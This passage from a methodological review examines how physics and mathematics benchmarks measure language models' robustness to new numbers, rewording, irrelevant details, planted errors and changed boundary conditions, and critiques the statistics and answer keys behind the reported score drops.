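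These small counts also make it hard to compare the models. Imani and colleagues credit Claude 3.7 Sonnet with superior robustness because it has the highest consistency score, 14 groups out of 33, but the 95% confidence interval for that score runs from about 27% to 59%. Its lead over the runner-up, Qwen2.5-72B, is 4.7 points with a standard error of about 11. The number of groups also varies between models (32, 33, 53 and 63), which suggests that the researchers didn't score every model on the same groups, so some models may have had easier problems.

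### Harder arithmetic

Textbook problems often have convenient numbers, but a program that draws new values at random doesn't select for convenience. New values can also make an answer more sensitive to rounding. In the first variant of SymPyBench's winch problem, the motor consumes 3,034 W and uses 881 W for lifting. A model that rounds both powers to three significant figures before subtracting them gets a resistance within 0.2% of the correct value. In the other variant, the powers are 1,984 W and 1,892 W, which are so close that the same rounding makes the answer 2% too low. With a 1% tolerance, the grader would accept only the first answer, although the model used the same method both times.

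One way to control for arithmetic errors is to give the model a code interpreter, which runs programs the model writes. *SciDA* reports results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without one, though only for all four sciences combined. Without the tool, its score fell from 46.1% on the original numbers to 27.0% on new ones, a drop of 19.1 points. With it, the score fell from 49.8% to 38.3%, a drop of 11.6 points, which is about 40% smaller.

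With the tool, the drop shrank from 21.1 to 13.6 points on easy problems and from 21.6 to 10.6 on medium ones, but only from 11.8 to 9.9 on hard ones. The SciDA team writes that the tool helped most on hard problems, with both the original and the new numbers. This is true for the original numbers, but with new numbers medium problems gained the most, both in points and as a share of the score without the tool.

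The SciDA team also examined wrong answers to the problems with new numbers by hand. For o3 and the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, they sampled 50 problems per subject (35 for GPT-4o in chemistry). They sorted the errors into logical errors, such as a wrong formula, and calculation errors, which included confused units and answers with the wrong precision. Calculation errors made up at least two thirds of the total in every subject except biology, where the two types were about equally common.

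Both results suggest that weak arithmetic contributes to the drop, but they don't explain why it did less damage on the original problems, where a model that calculates every answer should also make slips. The original numbers may be easier, or the model may have remembered the original answer or some of the intermediate values and so had less to calculate. In the second case, its mistakes on the variants would be calculation errors even though the drop came from memorisation. A code interpreter would shrink that drop too, because remembering an answer helps less when the model can calculate reliably. Memorisation may therefore account for some of the 7.5 points that the tool removed, and the remaining 11.6 points could partly reflect faulty answer keys or poor use of the tool rather than memorisation.

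To separate these explanations, researchers need to classify errors on the original problems too and control how difficult the new numbers are. Yang, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025) did both for school mathematics in *Evaluating Robustness of LLMs to Numerical Variations in Mathematical Reasoning*. They turned 250 GSM8K questions into templates and generated two sets of 1,000 variants from each. One set used numbers from 1 to 99, a range similar to that of the originals, and the other used numbers up to 9,999. They then used a language model to replace the numbers in each wrong solution with variables. If the resulting formula matched the template's, they counted the error as a calculation error, and otherwise as a reasoning error.

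Averaged over six openly available models from 2023 and 2024, calculation errors rose from 3.3% of all solutions on the original questions to 17.9% with small numbers and 44.8% with large ones. Reasoning errors rose from 9.9% to 14.1% and 19.2%. About four fifths of the extra errors were calculation errors, and the rest were reasoning errors, even though the correct method had stayed the same. The size of the numbers can't fully explain the drop, because scores also fell with small numbers. Memorisation is a reasonable suspicion, since Yang and colleagues took the questions from GSM8K's training set, which developers often use to train models. Their automatic classification of errors is imperfect, as it converted solutions correctly only about 90% of the time in a preliminary check.

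*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-examines GSM-Symbolic, a well-known set of GSM8K variants, and accounts for the size of the numbers in each question. After this adjustment, five models showed no statistically significant difference in scores between originals and variants with any of the prompts tested. A difference may still exist, and the study covered only older, openly available models with fewer than 30 billion parameters.

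Researchers can also remove the arithmetic from the question. Some SymPyBench problems exist in two multiple-choice versions, one with formulas as options and one with numbers. Llama 4 Maverick chose the right formula 95.7% of the time but the right number only 65.2% of the time. For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 81.5% and 47.6%. Imani and colleagues read 100 of the answers and attributed the gap mainly to mistakes in calculation and unit conversion.

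Imani and colleagues also checked how often a model that had picked the wrong number for a problem picked the right formula for it. Maverick did so 95.0% of the time, almost exactly its usual rate, which suggests that its numerical errors had little to do with choosing a formula. Llama 3.1 405B did so only 60.9% of the time. They take this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning, but the model's rate on all formula questions was even lower, at 57.2%. Its numerical errors therefore don't appear to come from choosing the wrong formula either, although it often chose the wrong one.

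This control helps separate arithmetic from everything else, but it doesn't show whether a model derived its answer or matched a pattern. A model can pick a familiar formula from four options without deriving it.

Imani and colleagues found one such error when they asked Qwen2.5-72B for the electric field 0.00567 m from a charge of 2.09 × 10⁻⁹ C. The model used the right formula, E = kq/r², but answered 587.5 N/C instead of 584,440 N/C. It most likely dropped a factor of 1,000, because multiplying its answer by 1,000 gives a value within 1% of the correct one. Nothing in the answer suggests that it remembered a different problem.

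Awkward numbers may also lengthen a model's working until its reply exceeds the benchmark's length limit. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a tool for running benchmarks, a reply cut off before its final answer scores zero on one physics test, for reasons unrelated to physics ability. Researchers can raise the limit and count unfinished replies separately.

### Faulty answer keys

The braking car in the previous section showed how new numbers can make an answer key wrong. A block on a slope shows how often this can happen. Suppose the block is released from rest on a 30° slope, and the question asks for its acceleration. If the coefficient of friction is μ = 0.45, the block slides, and the acceleration is

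a = g(sin 30° − μ cos 30°) = 1.08 m/s².

SymPyBench typically changes inputs by 20 to 50%, so a variant could have a friction coefficient μ of 0.675. The formula then gives an acceleration of −0.83 m/s², which would mean that a block released from rest accelerates up the slope. The correct answer is zero, because friction holds the block in place unless μ is less than tan 30°, or 0.577.

As with the car, a model marked against this key gains marks by pattern matching and loses them by deriving the answer. If the program left the angle unchanged and changed μ by 20 to 50% in either direction, with all changes equally likely, the block would stay put in about 36% of this template's variants, so the fault would not be rare.

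Faulty answer keys lower scores more when a model has to get every variant right. If 5% of the variants had wrong keys, scattered at random, a model that solved everything correctly would lose 5 points of average accuracy but, with three variants per problem, about 14 points of all-variants accuracy. Nobody has published the share of faulty variants for ABench-Physics, SciDA or SymPyBench, so we can't subtract their effect from the reported drops.

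The best control is to prevent the fault by writing the conditions for a valid problem into the template. Yang and colleagues did this by hand for each of their templates. In one, a pack of sugar costs a certain number of dollars less than a kilogram of apples, so the program rejects values that would make the sugar's price zero or negative. They applied such conditions to intermediate results as well as the final answer. For the block, the template could require μ to be less than the tangent of the angle, or the code could return zero whenever the block doesn't move.

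For an existing benchmark, researchers can look for variants on which several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, and have a physicist solve those variants. They should also check a sample of the answers that the grader accepted, to catch cases in which a wrong answer matched a faulty key.

Grader errors can also lower scores on changed problems. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* reports that existing graders have biases in how they handle units, simplification and precision. A bias that affected originals and variants equally would not change the drop much, but new numbers can make it affect the variants more. For example, a model might give the original answer as 0.60 m but the variant's answer, 0.0237 m, as 2.37 cm. A grader that ignored the unit would reject only the second.

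### Small samples and unequal comparisons

When there are few problems, a score can easily drop by chance, and the usual calculation can overstate or understate the uncertainty in that drop. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), for example, compares a model's score on 100 original GSM8K questions with its scores on 50 sets of variants of those questions. It uses a one-sample t-test to check whether the mean of the 50 scores differs from the original score, which the test treats as a fixed value. The difference was significant for nearly all the models, with Llama3-8B and GPT-4o as exceptions.

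However, a score on 100 questions has sampling error. Suppose a model scores 90% on the originals and averages 87% on the 50 sets, with a standard deviation of 3 points between sets. The mean of the 50 scores has a standard error of 0.4 points, so in the one-sample test the 3-point difference is about seven standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence of a real difference. But the original score of 90 out of 100 has a standard error of 3 points. When the test includes that error, the difference is only about one standard error.

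The paper reports that Ivanova and colleagues raised this objection in 2025 and recommended a two-sample test, which allows for uncertainty in both scores. The GSM-Symbolic researchers reply that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point. Their reply is hard to accept when the main point is that scores fell, because the test determines whether a small fall needs explaining.

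A two-sample test treats originals and variants as unrelated questions, even though each variant comes from a particular original and is likely to be hard if that original is hard. A paired test accounts for this connection by leaving out the problems that the model got right both times or wrong both times. It then compares the number of problems the model solved only in the original form with the number it solved only in the variant form.

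Suppose a model solves 75 of 100 original problems and 65 of their 100 variants, having lost 15 problems and gained 5. If the new numbers had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time. This is a paired test. In a two-sample test on the same scores, the probability of a difference at least this large would be about 12%. The paired test therefore gives evidence of an effect that the two-sample test would miss. However, it requires the result for every problem, and the published tables for ABench-Physics and SciDA give only totals.

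Even a paired test can't show whether a result changed because of the new numbers or would have changed anyway if the model had answered the original again, which is another reason to test the original several times. If a model solves an original in 8 out of 10 attempts and its variants in 8 out of 10, one failure on a variant means very little. If it solves the original every time and the variants only half the time, the new numbers clearly affect its score on that problem, whether through memorisation, arithmetic or a faulty answer key.

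### Problems chosen by their scores

Scores can also fall because researchers used a model's answers to decide which problems to keep. Suppose they keep only the original problems that a model solved and test it on changed versions. Its score on the originals is 100% by construction. But some of those successes were lucky, so the model would fail some of the same problems on a second attempt, even if nothing in them changed.

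The beta distribution fitted to Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how large this effect can be. If a model with that distribution solved a problem once, its chance of solving it again would be (a + 1)/(a + b + 1), or 82%. If the researchers kept only the problems that the model had solved and asked them again unchanged, its score would fall from 100% to 82%. If they kept only the problems it had failed, its score would rise from 0% to 54%, which could hide a real effect of changing the problems.

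The 400 fixed problems in ABench-Physics went through this second type of selection. Zhang and colleagues chose them partly because models tended to give long answers and score badly on them. These problems have no variants, so the selection didn't affect the published drops. But if someone made variants of them now and used the screening results as the original scores, the models used in the screening would probably seem to improve. Other models would not get this advantage, so comparing them with the screening models would also be unfair.

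To keep the choice of problems from distorting the measured drop, researchers have to discard the answers they used to choose them, ask every model the original questions again, and calculate the drop from the new scores.

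## Rewording, irrelevant details and planted errors

Unlike new numbers, a change that preserves the correct answer keeps the arithmetic the same and lets graders use the original answer key, provided that the change really has no effect on the physics. If a model then gets the answer wrong more often, it is reacting to something that should not matter. However, a model that has memorized the original answer can still get the problem right by repeating it.

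Researchers change the problems by rewording the question or adding an irrelevant detail. In a related test, they keep the question the same but give the model a partly finished solution that contains a mistake.

### Three phrasings of one problem

Imani and colleagues compared three models' accuracy on SymPyBench's three machine-written phrasings of each question. Llama 4 Maverick scored 64.2%, 63.5% and 64.9%; Llama 4 Scout scored 49.6%, 50.6% and 50.3%; and Llama 3.1 405B scored 34.0%, 34.1% and 35.2%. Maverick had the widest gap, at 1.3 points, but its accuracy also varied by 1.1 points between repeated rounds, so rewording the questions made hardly more difference than asking them again.

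However, as with the repeated rounds, equal averages don't show that a model solved the same problems each time. The comparison also has no separate score for the textbook's own wording. A model that recognised problems from that wording could lose this advantage equally on all three phrasings, so the scores would still match.

### From engineering problems to pure mathematics

In *EngiBench*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote engineering problems more drastically. Their benchmark has 1,760 problems, many from public benchmarks, at three levels of difficulty. Level 1 problems take one step, Level 2 problems take several, and Level 3 consists of 43 open-ended design tasks.

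For Levels 1 and 2, a language model wrote three new versions of each problem, and people checked them. The first has new wording, new numbers or both. The second lists the relevant formulas, constants and unit conversions above the question. The third removes the engineering context and leaves only the mathematics. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of 16 models released by mid-2025.

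| Version | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 66.6 |
| New wording or numbers | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Formulas supplied | 85.5 | 68.6 |
| Pure mathematics | 89.4 | 79.2 |

New wording or numbers lowered the average score by 1.4 points on Level 1 and 5.0 points on Level 2. The drop on Level 2 ranged widely between models, with Alibaba's small Qwen2.5-7B losing 11.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash losing 1.2. Zhou and colleagues interpret the larger drops as a sign that models rely on surface patterns.

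They asked the rewriting model to make the answer as difficult as possible while keeping it correct, so another possible explanation is that the new versions are harder. Some also have new numbers, which can lower a score by making the arithmetic harder or introducing errors in the answer key.

The Level 3 tasks are a cleaner test of wording, because rewriting them kept all the numbers and the reasoning. The average score went from 5.37 to 5.34 out of 10. Eight of the 16 models did slightly better on the reworded tasks and eight slightly worse, as one would expect if the wording had no effect.

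The pure mathematics versions raised accuracy much more, and an example from the rewriting instructions shows why. A platform 2 m wide sinks 0.01 m under a load of 60 kg, and the solver must find its length. This requires knowing that the platform sinks until it has displaced an extra 60 kg of water. Since water has a density of 1,000 kg/m³, the length times 2 × 0.01 × 1,000 must equal 60, so the platform is 3 m long. The mathematics version defines x as 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1,000), so the solver only has to do the arithmetic.

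The gain therefore comes from having the description already turned into a calculation. Doing this includes remembering the right formula, but that seems to have been the smaller part of the difficulty. On Level 2, supplying the formulas raised the average by 2.0 points over the originals, while setting up the whole calculation raised it by 12.6. Models seem to have had more trouble deciding which formula to use and where each quantity belonged in it.

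The averages reported by Zhou and colleagues don't support their further conclusion that most Level 1 failures have causes other than weak calculation. Models failed 17.1% of the original Level 1 problems and 10.6% of the mathematics versions, so removing the engineering eliminated only about 38% of the failures, the same share as at Level 2. The remaining failures may be calculation errors, although faulty answer keys or poor rewriting could account for some.

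Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) read models' solutions to problems in *PHYBench* to find the difficult step. The benchmark has 500 problems, from school exercises to olympiad level, which students at Peking University adapted or wrote. Each answer is a formula, so there is little arithmetic to get wrong. The researchers took 50 problems and found the first mistake in each failed solution from seven models.

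Their percentages imply that, depending on the model, 71 to 93% of first mistakes occurred when the model introduced a new equation based on the physics. One example is assuming that angular momentum is conserved when a magnetic field exerts a torque. Only 1 to 12% were errors in rearranging equations the model already had, and the remaining 4 to 21% came from misunderstanding the situation described.

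Results on both benchmarks therefore suggest that setting up equations is a major source of error. It accounts for a larger share of the errors in PHYBench, perhaps because five of its seven models were reasoning models and its answers needed no numerical calculation.

### What makes a detail distracting

Some irrelevant details are easier to dismiss than others. Suppose a question asks how much work a gas does when it expands from 2.0 to 3.0 litres at a constant pressure of 100 kPa. The work is the pressure times the change in volume, or 100 J. Without changing the answer, a researcher could add that the cylinder is blue, that it has a mass of 1.2 kg, or that it holds 0.080 mol of gas, initially at 300 K.

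The colour gives a solver nothing to calculate with. The mass is a number, but no standard formula for the work of an expanding gas contains the mass of the cylinder. The amount of gas and its temperature are more dangerous, because together with the two volumes they are exactly what another familiar formula needs:

W = nRT ln(V₂/V₁).

Here n is the amount of gas, R the gas constant, T the temperature, and V₁ and V₂ the volumes. The formula gives 81 J. But it applies only at constant temperature, and a gas that expands like this at constant pressure warms from 300 K to 450 K. An answer of 81 J would suggest that the model used the formula because the inputs were available, without checking whether it applied.

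The researcher has to be careful with the wording too. If the added sentence said that the gas stayed at 300 K, it would contradict the constant pressure, and the variant would have no correct answer. (Leaving out information that the solver needs can also make a problem unanswerable, but that changes the problem itself.)

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) systematically varied the irrelevant details added to school mathematics problems. Each variant in their benchmark, GSM-IC, adds one irrelevant sentence to one of 100 problems from GSM8K. The sentence may be on or off the problem's topic, and may mention either someone connected with a person in the problem or a stranger. It usually contains a number, either within a factor of ten of some number in the problem or its solution, or far outside that range. For example,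 in a problem about how many tickets Jeanne needs for fairground rides, the added sentence might give the distance her neighbour rides to the bus station, or the shoe size of someone called Ada. Combining these features produced 58,052 variants.

Some of these irrelevant sentences are easy to spot. *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of GSM-IC and of another dataset, in which a problem about cats in a pet shop also mentions the humidity. A model could learn to ignore sentences about humidity. The paper instead uses a language model to write details connected to the quantities in the problem, and then to check and revise them.

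In one of their examples, five friends share a $25 restaurant bill, and the added sentence introduces a $5 service fee on bills over $26. The fee doesn't apply, but the solver has to add up the bill to find that out. A physics problem could similarly mention a rope's breaking strength when the tension turns out to be too low to break it.

### Scores with irrelevant details

Several tests have measured how much irrelevant details lower scores on school mathematics problems. The results are only indirect evidence about physics, because a solver there often needs to know a law to judge whether a detail matters. The models tested were also all released in 2025 or earlier.

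Shi and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, Codex and GPT-3.5, using several prompting methods. A model succeeded with every type of added sentence on at most 18% of the problems it had solved without one. This is a form of all-variants accuracy, which can be very low even when the error rate is small if each problem has many variants.

In GSM-IC, scores depended on whether the added sentence shared names with the problem, but the size of the number in it made no notable difference. Telling the models they could ignore irrelevant information improved their scores. When the researchers sampled 20 solutions to each problem, at least one was correct 99.7% of the time. The models could therefore find the right solution despite the distraction, but they did so less reliably.

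GSM-Symbolic (2024), the set of GSM8K variants whose statistics other researchers have disputed, includes a collection called NoOp, short for "no operation". NoOp adds statements that look relevant but don't change the calculation. Yang, Li and colleagues summarise the result by saying that performance dropped significantly for models of different sizes.

Later work controlled the number of irrelevant details. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes GSM-DC, a benchmark generated by a program. The program creates a network of quantities, some of which depend on others, and picks out the chain of calculations that leads to the answer. It then attaches quantities that the answer doesn't depend on and turns everything into sentences in a shuffled order.

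One problem asks how many meat markets a campus has and also states that the number of seafood supermarkets equals the number of meat markets plus two other quantities. That statement is on topic and uses the quantities that matter, but a solver doesn't need it. To keep the arithmetic easy, the benchmark replaces every result with its remainder after division by 5.

The researchers increased the number of irrelevant details in five-step problems from one to 15, and counted a solution only if every step in the written working was correct. The score of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% to 19%, and that of GPT-4.1 from 26% to 2%. Accuracy on the final answer also fell but stayed relatively high, so grading only final answers would have given higher scores.

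GSM-DC also reports that irrelevant details reduce performance more in longer problems. It describes the error rate as roughly proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of details, and gives Grok-3-Beta a δ of 0.11 on two-step problems and 0.49 on five-step problems. But in the five-step scores above, the error rate rose from 57% to 81%, which corresponds to a δ of only about 0.13. The published δ may describe another of the paper's measures, such as final-answer accuracy.

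For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) wrote irrelevant details by hand and added them to 60 school problems in Bangla. They made four versions of each problem, with one to four added details. Every detail fits the story and contains one number. With two details, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 both lost about 20% in accuracy. The published prompt calls for the answer only, without explanation or steps, and the loss might be smaller if the models could write out their working.

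An added detail can cause a model to get a problem wrong. In one problem, two boys, Mintu and Sentu, have toy cars. If Sentu gave Mintu two cars, they would have the same number, but if he took two from Mintu, he would have twice as many as Mintu. Mintu therefore has 10 cars and Sentu has 14. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the original problem, but when the researchers added the true statement that the boys had fewer than 25 cars in total, it answered 6 for Mintu and 10 for Sentu. These numbers fit the first exchange but not the second, which would leave Sentu with 12 cars and Mintu with 4.

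When the researchers also gave the price of each car, the model correctly labeled the price irrelevant but gave the same wrong answer as before. The price therefore doesn't explain the error.

Prama and colleagues also translated the 60 problems into English, which changed the wording but not the answers. Accuracy rose by about 6.5% for both models. That is a difference of around four problems, which could be due to chance.

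EngiBench's results on excess information are more favourable. Its Level 3 scores include a mark for picking out the relevant information from long descriptions, and models did better on this than on applying engineering knowledge or handling uncertainty. However, this mark doesn't compare the same task with and without the excess information, so it doesn't measure how much the extra text lowered their performance.

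### Continuing a solution that contains an error

Researchers can test whether a model ignores irrelevant details and whether it rejects mistaken statements. In PHYBench's planted-error test, the researchers gave each model a problem and the beginning of a solution, then asked it to continue. In most runs the partial solution contained a deliberate mistake, and the model could reach the correct answer only by correcting or disregarding it.

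The errors all concern one problem, about the atmosphere of Mars. The problem gives a formula for the density of the atmosphere at each height and asks for the temperature. The solution combines the ideal gas law, which relates pressure, density and temperature, with the rule that pressure falls with height because each layer supports the weight of the gas above it:

dP/dh = −ρg, where g = GM/(R + h)².

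Here P is the pressure, ρ the density, h the height and g the strength of gravity. G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the mass and radius of Mars. The correct temperature is inversely proportional to R + h, so the atmosphere gets colder with height.

The researchers used two baselines. In the first, the model received only the problem. In the second, it also received a correct partial solution. The second baseline shows whether being given someone else's working, even a correct one, affects the score. The researchers then planted six errors. Five alter the term (R + h)², and one puts g in the wrong place in the pressure equation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and notes whether the units in the altered equation still match. If they don't match, the equation must be wrong.

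| What the model received | Units match? | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini | o4-mini | o1-preview | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | – | 97 | 97 | 98 | 83 | 94 | 66 |
| Correct partial solution | Yes | 100 | 98 | 98 | 89 | 81 | 93 |
| (R + h)² changed to R + h | No | 93 | 64 | 88 | 55 | 9 | 0 |
| (R + h)² changed to (R − h)² | Yes | 95 | 39 | 85 | 70 | 15 | 97 |
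| (R + h)² changed to R − h | No | 100 | 99 | 97 | 72 | 70 | 73 |
| (R + h)² changed to R² | Yes | 78 | 37 | 73 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
| (R + h)² changed to R | No | 95 | 78 | 90 | 54 | 14 | 0 |
| −ρg changed to −ρ/g | No | 100 | 94 | 95 | 90 | 83 | 12 |

(The paper describes the change to R as a wrong sign and a missing h, but the expression it prints lacks the h and the square.) GPT-4o is missing from the table because it solved the problem only 4% of the time on its own and at most 1% of the time with a partial solution. These rates are too low to show whether the errors affected it.

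DeepSeek-R1 fell from 97% to 37% when the partial solution had R² instead of (R + h)². According to Qiu and colleagues, R1 finds errors mainly by checking units and special cases, and the scores in the table are consistent with this. With R², the units still match, and the formula is correct at the surface, where h is zero. The same is true of (R − h)², on which R1 scored 39%. R1 scored between 64% and 99% on the four errors that make the units inconsistent.

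The change to R² is also the easiest of the six to defend. It treats gravity as equally strong at all heights, which is a standard approximation close to a planet's surface. The problem describes the atmosphere as very thin, and one response printed in the paper briefly considers whether this means that h is small. The approximation fails badly here, since continuing correctly from R² gives an atmosphere that gets hotter with height instead of colder. But a model that accepts R² may be wrong about when the approximation holds, which is a different fault from not reading the step at all.

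Gemini 2.5 Pro was least affected by the errors. It scored at least 93% with five of the six, but 78% with R², which is 19 percentage points lower than with the problem alone. Qiu and colleagues overlook this result when they write that the model stayed within 8 points.

The baseline with a correct partial solution lowered o1-preview's score by 13 points, so some of that model's losses on the planted errors may come from having to continue unfamiliar working. The same baseline raised DeepSeek-V3's score by 27 points, so comparing its scores with planted errors to its score on the problem alone would understate the harm the errors did.

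DeepSeek-V3 also scored 97% when the partial solution had R − h instead of R + h, although it scored 0% on three of the other errors. It may have reached the right answer by pattern matching, continuing with the familiar R + h without detecting the wrong sign.

### What a planted error measures

A planted error changes only the working that the model receives, not the problem or its correct answer. A model that remembers the original answer can ignore the faulty working and still be right, whereas repeating that answer on a numerical variant would be wrong. A model could also repair five of the six errors just by remembering Newton's law of gravitation. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the model derived its answer.

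A low score shows that the model often failed to correct the working, but it may still have detected the mistake. In one printed response, the model identifies the missing square, then considers whether to carry on anyway because the user asked it to continue. Telling the model to correct any mistakes would help show whether it missed an error or kept it to follow the user's request.

Qiu and colleagues sort the responses into three types. Superficial reasoning carries the error forward, genuine reasoning corrects it by considering what the quantities mean, and "pseudo-genuine" reasoning finds it through checks such as comparing units. The last label is harsh, because physicists routinely check units to catch their own mistakes. But such checks miss errors like R², as R1's scores show.

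Checking an answer can also miss an error if the check relies on the faulty step. When the partial solution lacked the square, one model concluded that the temperature was the same at every height. It then checked this result by substituting it into the pressure equation, which still contained the error.

Repeated runs on the Martian problem can make these percentages more precise, but they can't show how often a model would accept a mistake in another problem. To measure that, researchers would need to plant errors in many problems, including some whose correct equations are much less familiar than Newton's law.

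## Changed boundary conditions and assumptions

The original solution does not apply to a changed-condition variant, even when the two problems differ by a single word, so a model that reuses that solution gets the wrong answer.

### Three versions of a quantum problem

The particle in a box is one of the first problems in most quantum mechanics courses. A particle of mass m moves freely along a line of length L between two hard walls, and the task is to find its lowest energy. The squared magnitude of the particle's wavefunction ψ(x) gives the probability of finding it near x, and ψ(x) must be zero at both walls.

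Between the walls, ψ obeys the Schrödinger equation,

−(ħ²/2m) ψ″ = Eψ,

where E is the energy, ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and ψ″ is the second derivative of ψ. The solutions are sine and cosine waves with energy E = ħ²k²/(2m), where a larger k means a shorter wave. Only sin(kx) is zero at the left wall, where x = 0. It is also zero at the right wall if kL is a whole multiple of π. With k = 0 the wavefunction would vanish everywhere and there would be no particle, so the smallest possible k is π/L. The lowest energy is therefore π²ħ²/(2mL²).

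If the slope of the wavefunction, rather than its value, must be zero at the right-hand end, the wave is still sin(kx), but cos(kx) must now be zero at x = L. The smallest k that satisfies this is π/(2L), half the previous value, so the energy is a quarter as large, π²ħ²/(8mL²). A box of length 2L with the original conditions has the same lowest energy, because its lowest wavefunction is level at the midpoint and so its left half meets both of the new conditions.

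In a third version, the particle moves around a ring of circumference L. The ring has no ends, so the wavefunction only has to join up smoothly with itself after one lap. A constant wavefunction does this and has no curvature, so the lowest energy is zero.

All three questions ask for the lowest energy of a particle confined to a length L, so a model that has memorised the first answer could easily repeat it for the other two. Other wrong answers suggest different mistakes.

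| Variant | Correct answer | Wrong answer | What the model probably did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall at one end, zero slope at the other | π²ħ²/(8mL²) | π²ħ²/(2mL²) | Reused the solution for two walls |
| Wall at one end, zero slope at the other | π²ħ²/(8mL²) | 0 | Applied the slope condition at both ends |
| Ring | 0 | π²ħ²/(2mL²) | Reused the solution for two walls |
| Ring | 0 | 2π²ħ²/(mL²) | Found the ring's energies but ruled out k = 0, as for two walls |

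As with the string, the choice of quantity matters. The second-lowest energy is 2π²ħ²/(mL²) both on the ring and between two walls, so a model could reuse the two-wall solution and still answer a question about that energy correctly.

### Atmospheric formulas outside their range

Lu and colleagues give the two-wall condition as an example of a constraint that models must learn to check their answers against, but there seem to be very few controlled tests of whether models do this in physics. *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models* (Ran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides one for atmospheric and environmental science, concerning formulas that hold only within a certain range of conditions, or regime.

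One example is the extra heating caused by carbon dioxide. When its concentration rises from C₀ = 280 parts per million to C, the heating is about 5.35 ln(C/C₀) watts per square metre. For small increases, the simpler formula 5.35(C − C₀)/C₀ is nearly as accurate. At 290 parts per million the two formulas give 0.188 and 0.191, a difference of less than 2%, but at 560 they give 3.71 and 5.35. As with the braking car, changing one number makes the simpler formula fail, but here the researchers intended the failure and the answer key is correct.

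Ran and colleagues collected 72 such cases from textbooks and research papers, and had two people check each formula and its limits against the source. They wrote every problem in four versions:

- In the *inside* version, the standard formula holds.
- In the *outside* version, one quantity has moved beyond the formula's range.
- The *given* version adds the correct formula to the outside version.
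- The *flag* version adds only a warning that the standard treatment fails.

A problem qualified only if the standard formula came within 2% of the correct answer inside its valid range and missed it by at least 15% outside. The old solution therefore always gives a recognisably different number when the conditions are changed to fall outside that range. Each problem had 20 pairs of input values. The models wrote a program to calculate the answer, which limited the effect of weak arithmetic, and the grader allowed an error of 5%.

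The table shows the drop from inside to outside versions in percentage points, with each model's reasoning mode ("thinking") off and on.

| Model | Drop, thinking off | Drop, thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 57.1 | 54.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 45.8 | – |
| Ministral 3 14B | 43.9 | – |
| Granite 4.2 30B | 40.3 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.2 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 31.3 | 53.1 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 30.2 | 32.2 |
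| Qwen3.5-27B | 28.5 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.9 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27.6 | – |

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and MiniMax-M3 lost between 12 and 32 points with thinking off. Thinking reduced the drop for some models and increased it for others. A larger drop doesn't necessarily mean that thinking hurt performance, because a model that solves more of the inside versions has a higher score to fall from.

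Among the openly available models in the table, 32 to 69% of the wrong answers to outside versions were within 2% of the standard formula's value (46% for DeepSeek V4 Flash). Random errors would rarely land so close to that value.

Ran and colleagues also checked whether any change at all to a problem would have lowered the scores. They compared changes to textbook problems that made the original method fail with changes to a geometrical detail that left it valid. On a set of 54 problems changed in the first way, accuracy fell 12.7 points more than it did after the harmless changes (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 21.3). An earlier set of 38 problems gave a difference of 11.1 points, but its interval just included zero.

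Frontier models scored much higher with thinking on in a test of 46 textbook problems with changed conditions. V4 Flash scored 56.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% with thinking off, and both scored between 97% and 99% with it on. The test did not include the 72 cases behind the table, but the result suggests that a current model in its normal reasoning mode would avoid most of these mistakes.

This is still one study of one field, and it doesn't test friction, a change of reference frame or the boundary conditions of a quantum problem. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) describes a benchmark that includes related changes at research level. Many of the contributing physicists altered a calculation from a recent paper so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. These are good test problems, but measuring a drop in scores requires testing the models on the published versions too.

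Isolated examples also come from problems that nobody had changed. Ansari and colleagues describe a question about an exploding projectile. All four attempts applied a centre-of-mass argument to the places where the fragments landed. The centre of mass continues along the original path while every fragment is in the air, but this generally determines the average landing position only if the fragments land at the same time. In another problem, three attempts took a minus sign from a paper that calculates a related but different quantity. These cases look like pattern matching, but without a matched variant there is no way to tell how often the same model would make the mistake.

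### Noticing the change and knowing what to do about it

A model can fail on a changed-condition variant because it doesn't detect that the old formula no longer applies, or because it detects this but can't find a replacement. The given and flag versions help distinguish these two causes.

The warning alone raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 8.4 points. When models were given the correct formula, their accuracy on the outside problems recovered to between 8 points below and 14 points above their inside score. In a smaller test on 17 of the cases, V4 Flash solved 23% of the outside versions without help, 54% with a handbook of 60 formulas that included the right one, and 97% with the right formula alone. The models could evidently do the calculations. Much of their difficulty was in finding the correct formula, and some was in picking it out of a list.

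V4 Flash could also detect some cases where the standard formula failed. When asked about the formula alongside each problem, it labelled the formula invalid for 32% of outside versions and 6% of inside ones. But this judgement had little effect on its answers. Among its wrong answers, 53% matched the formula's value when it had rejected the formula, compared with 52% when it had accepted it.

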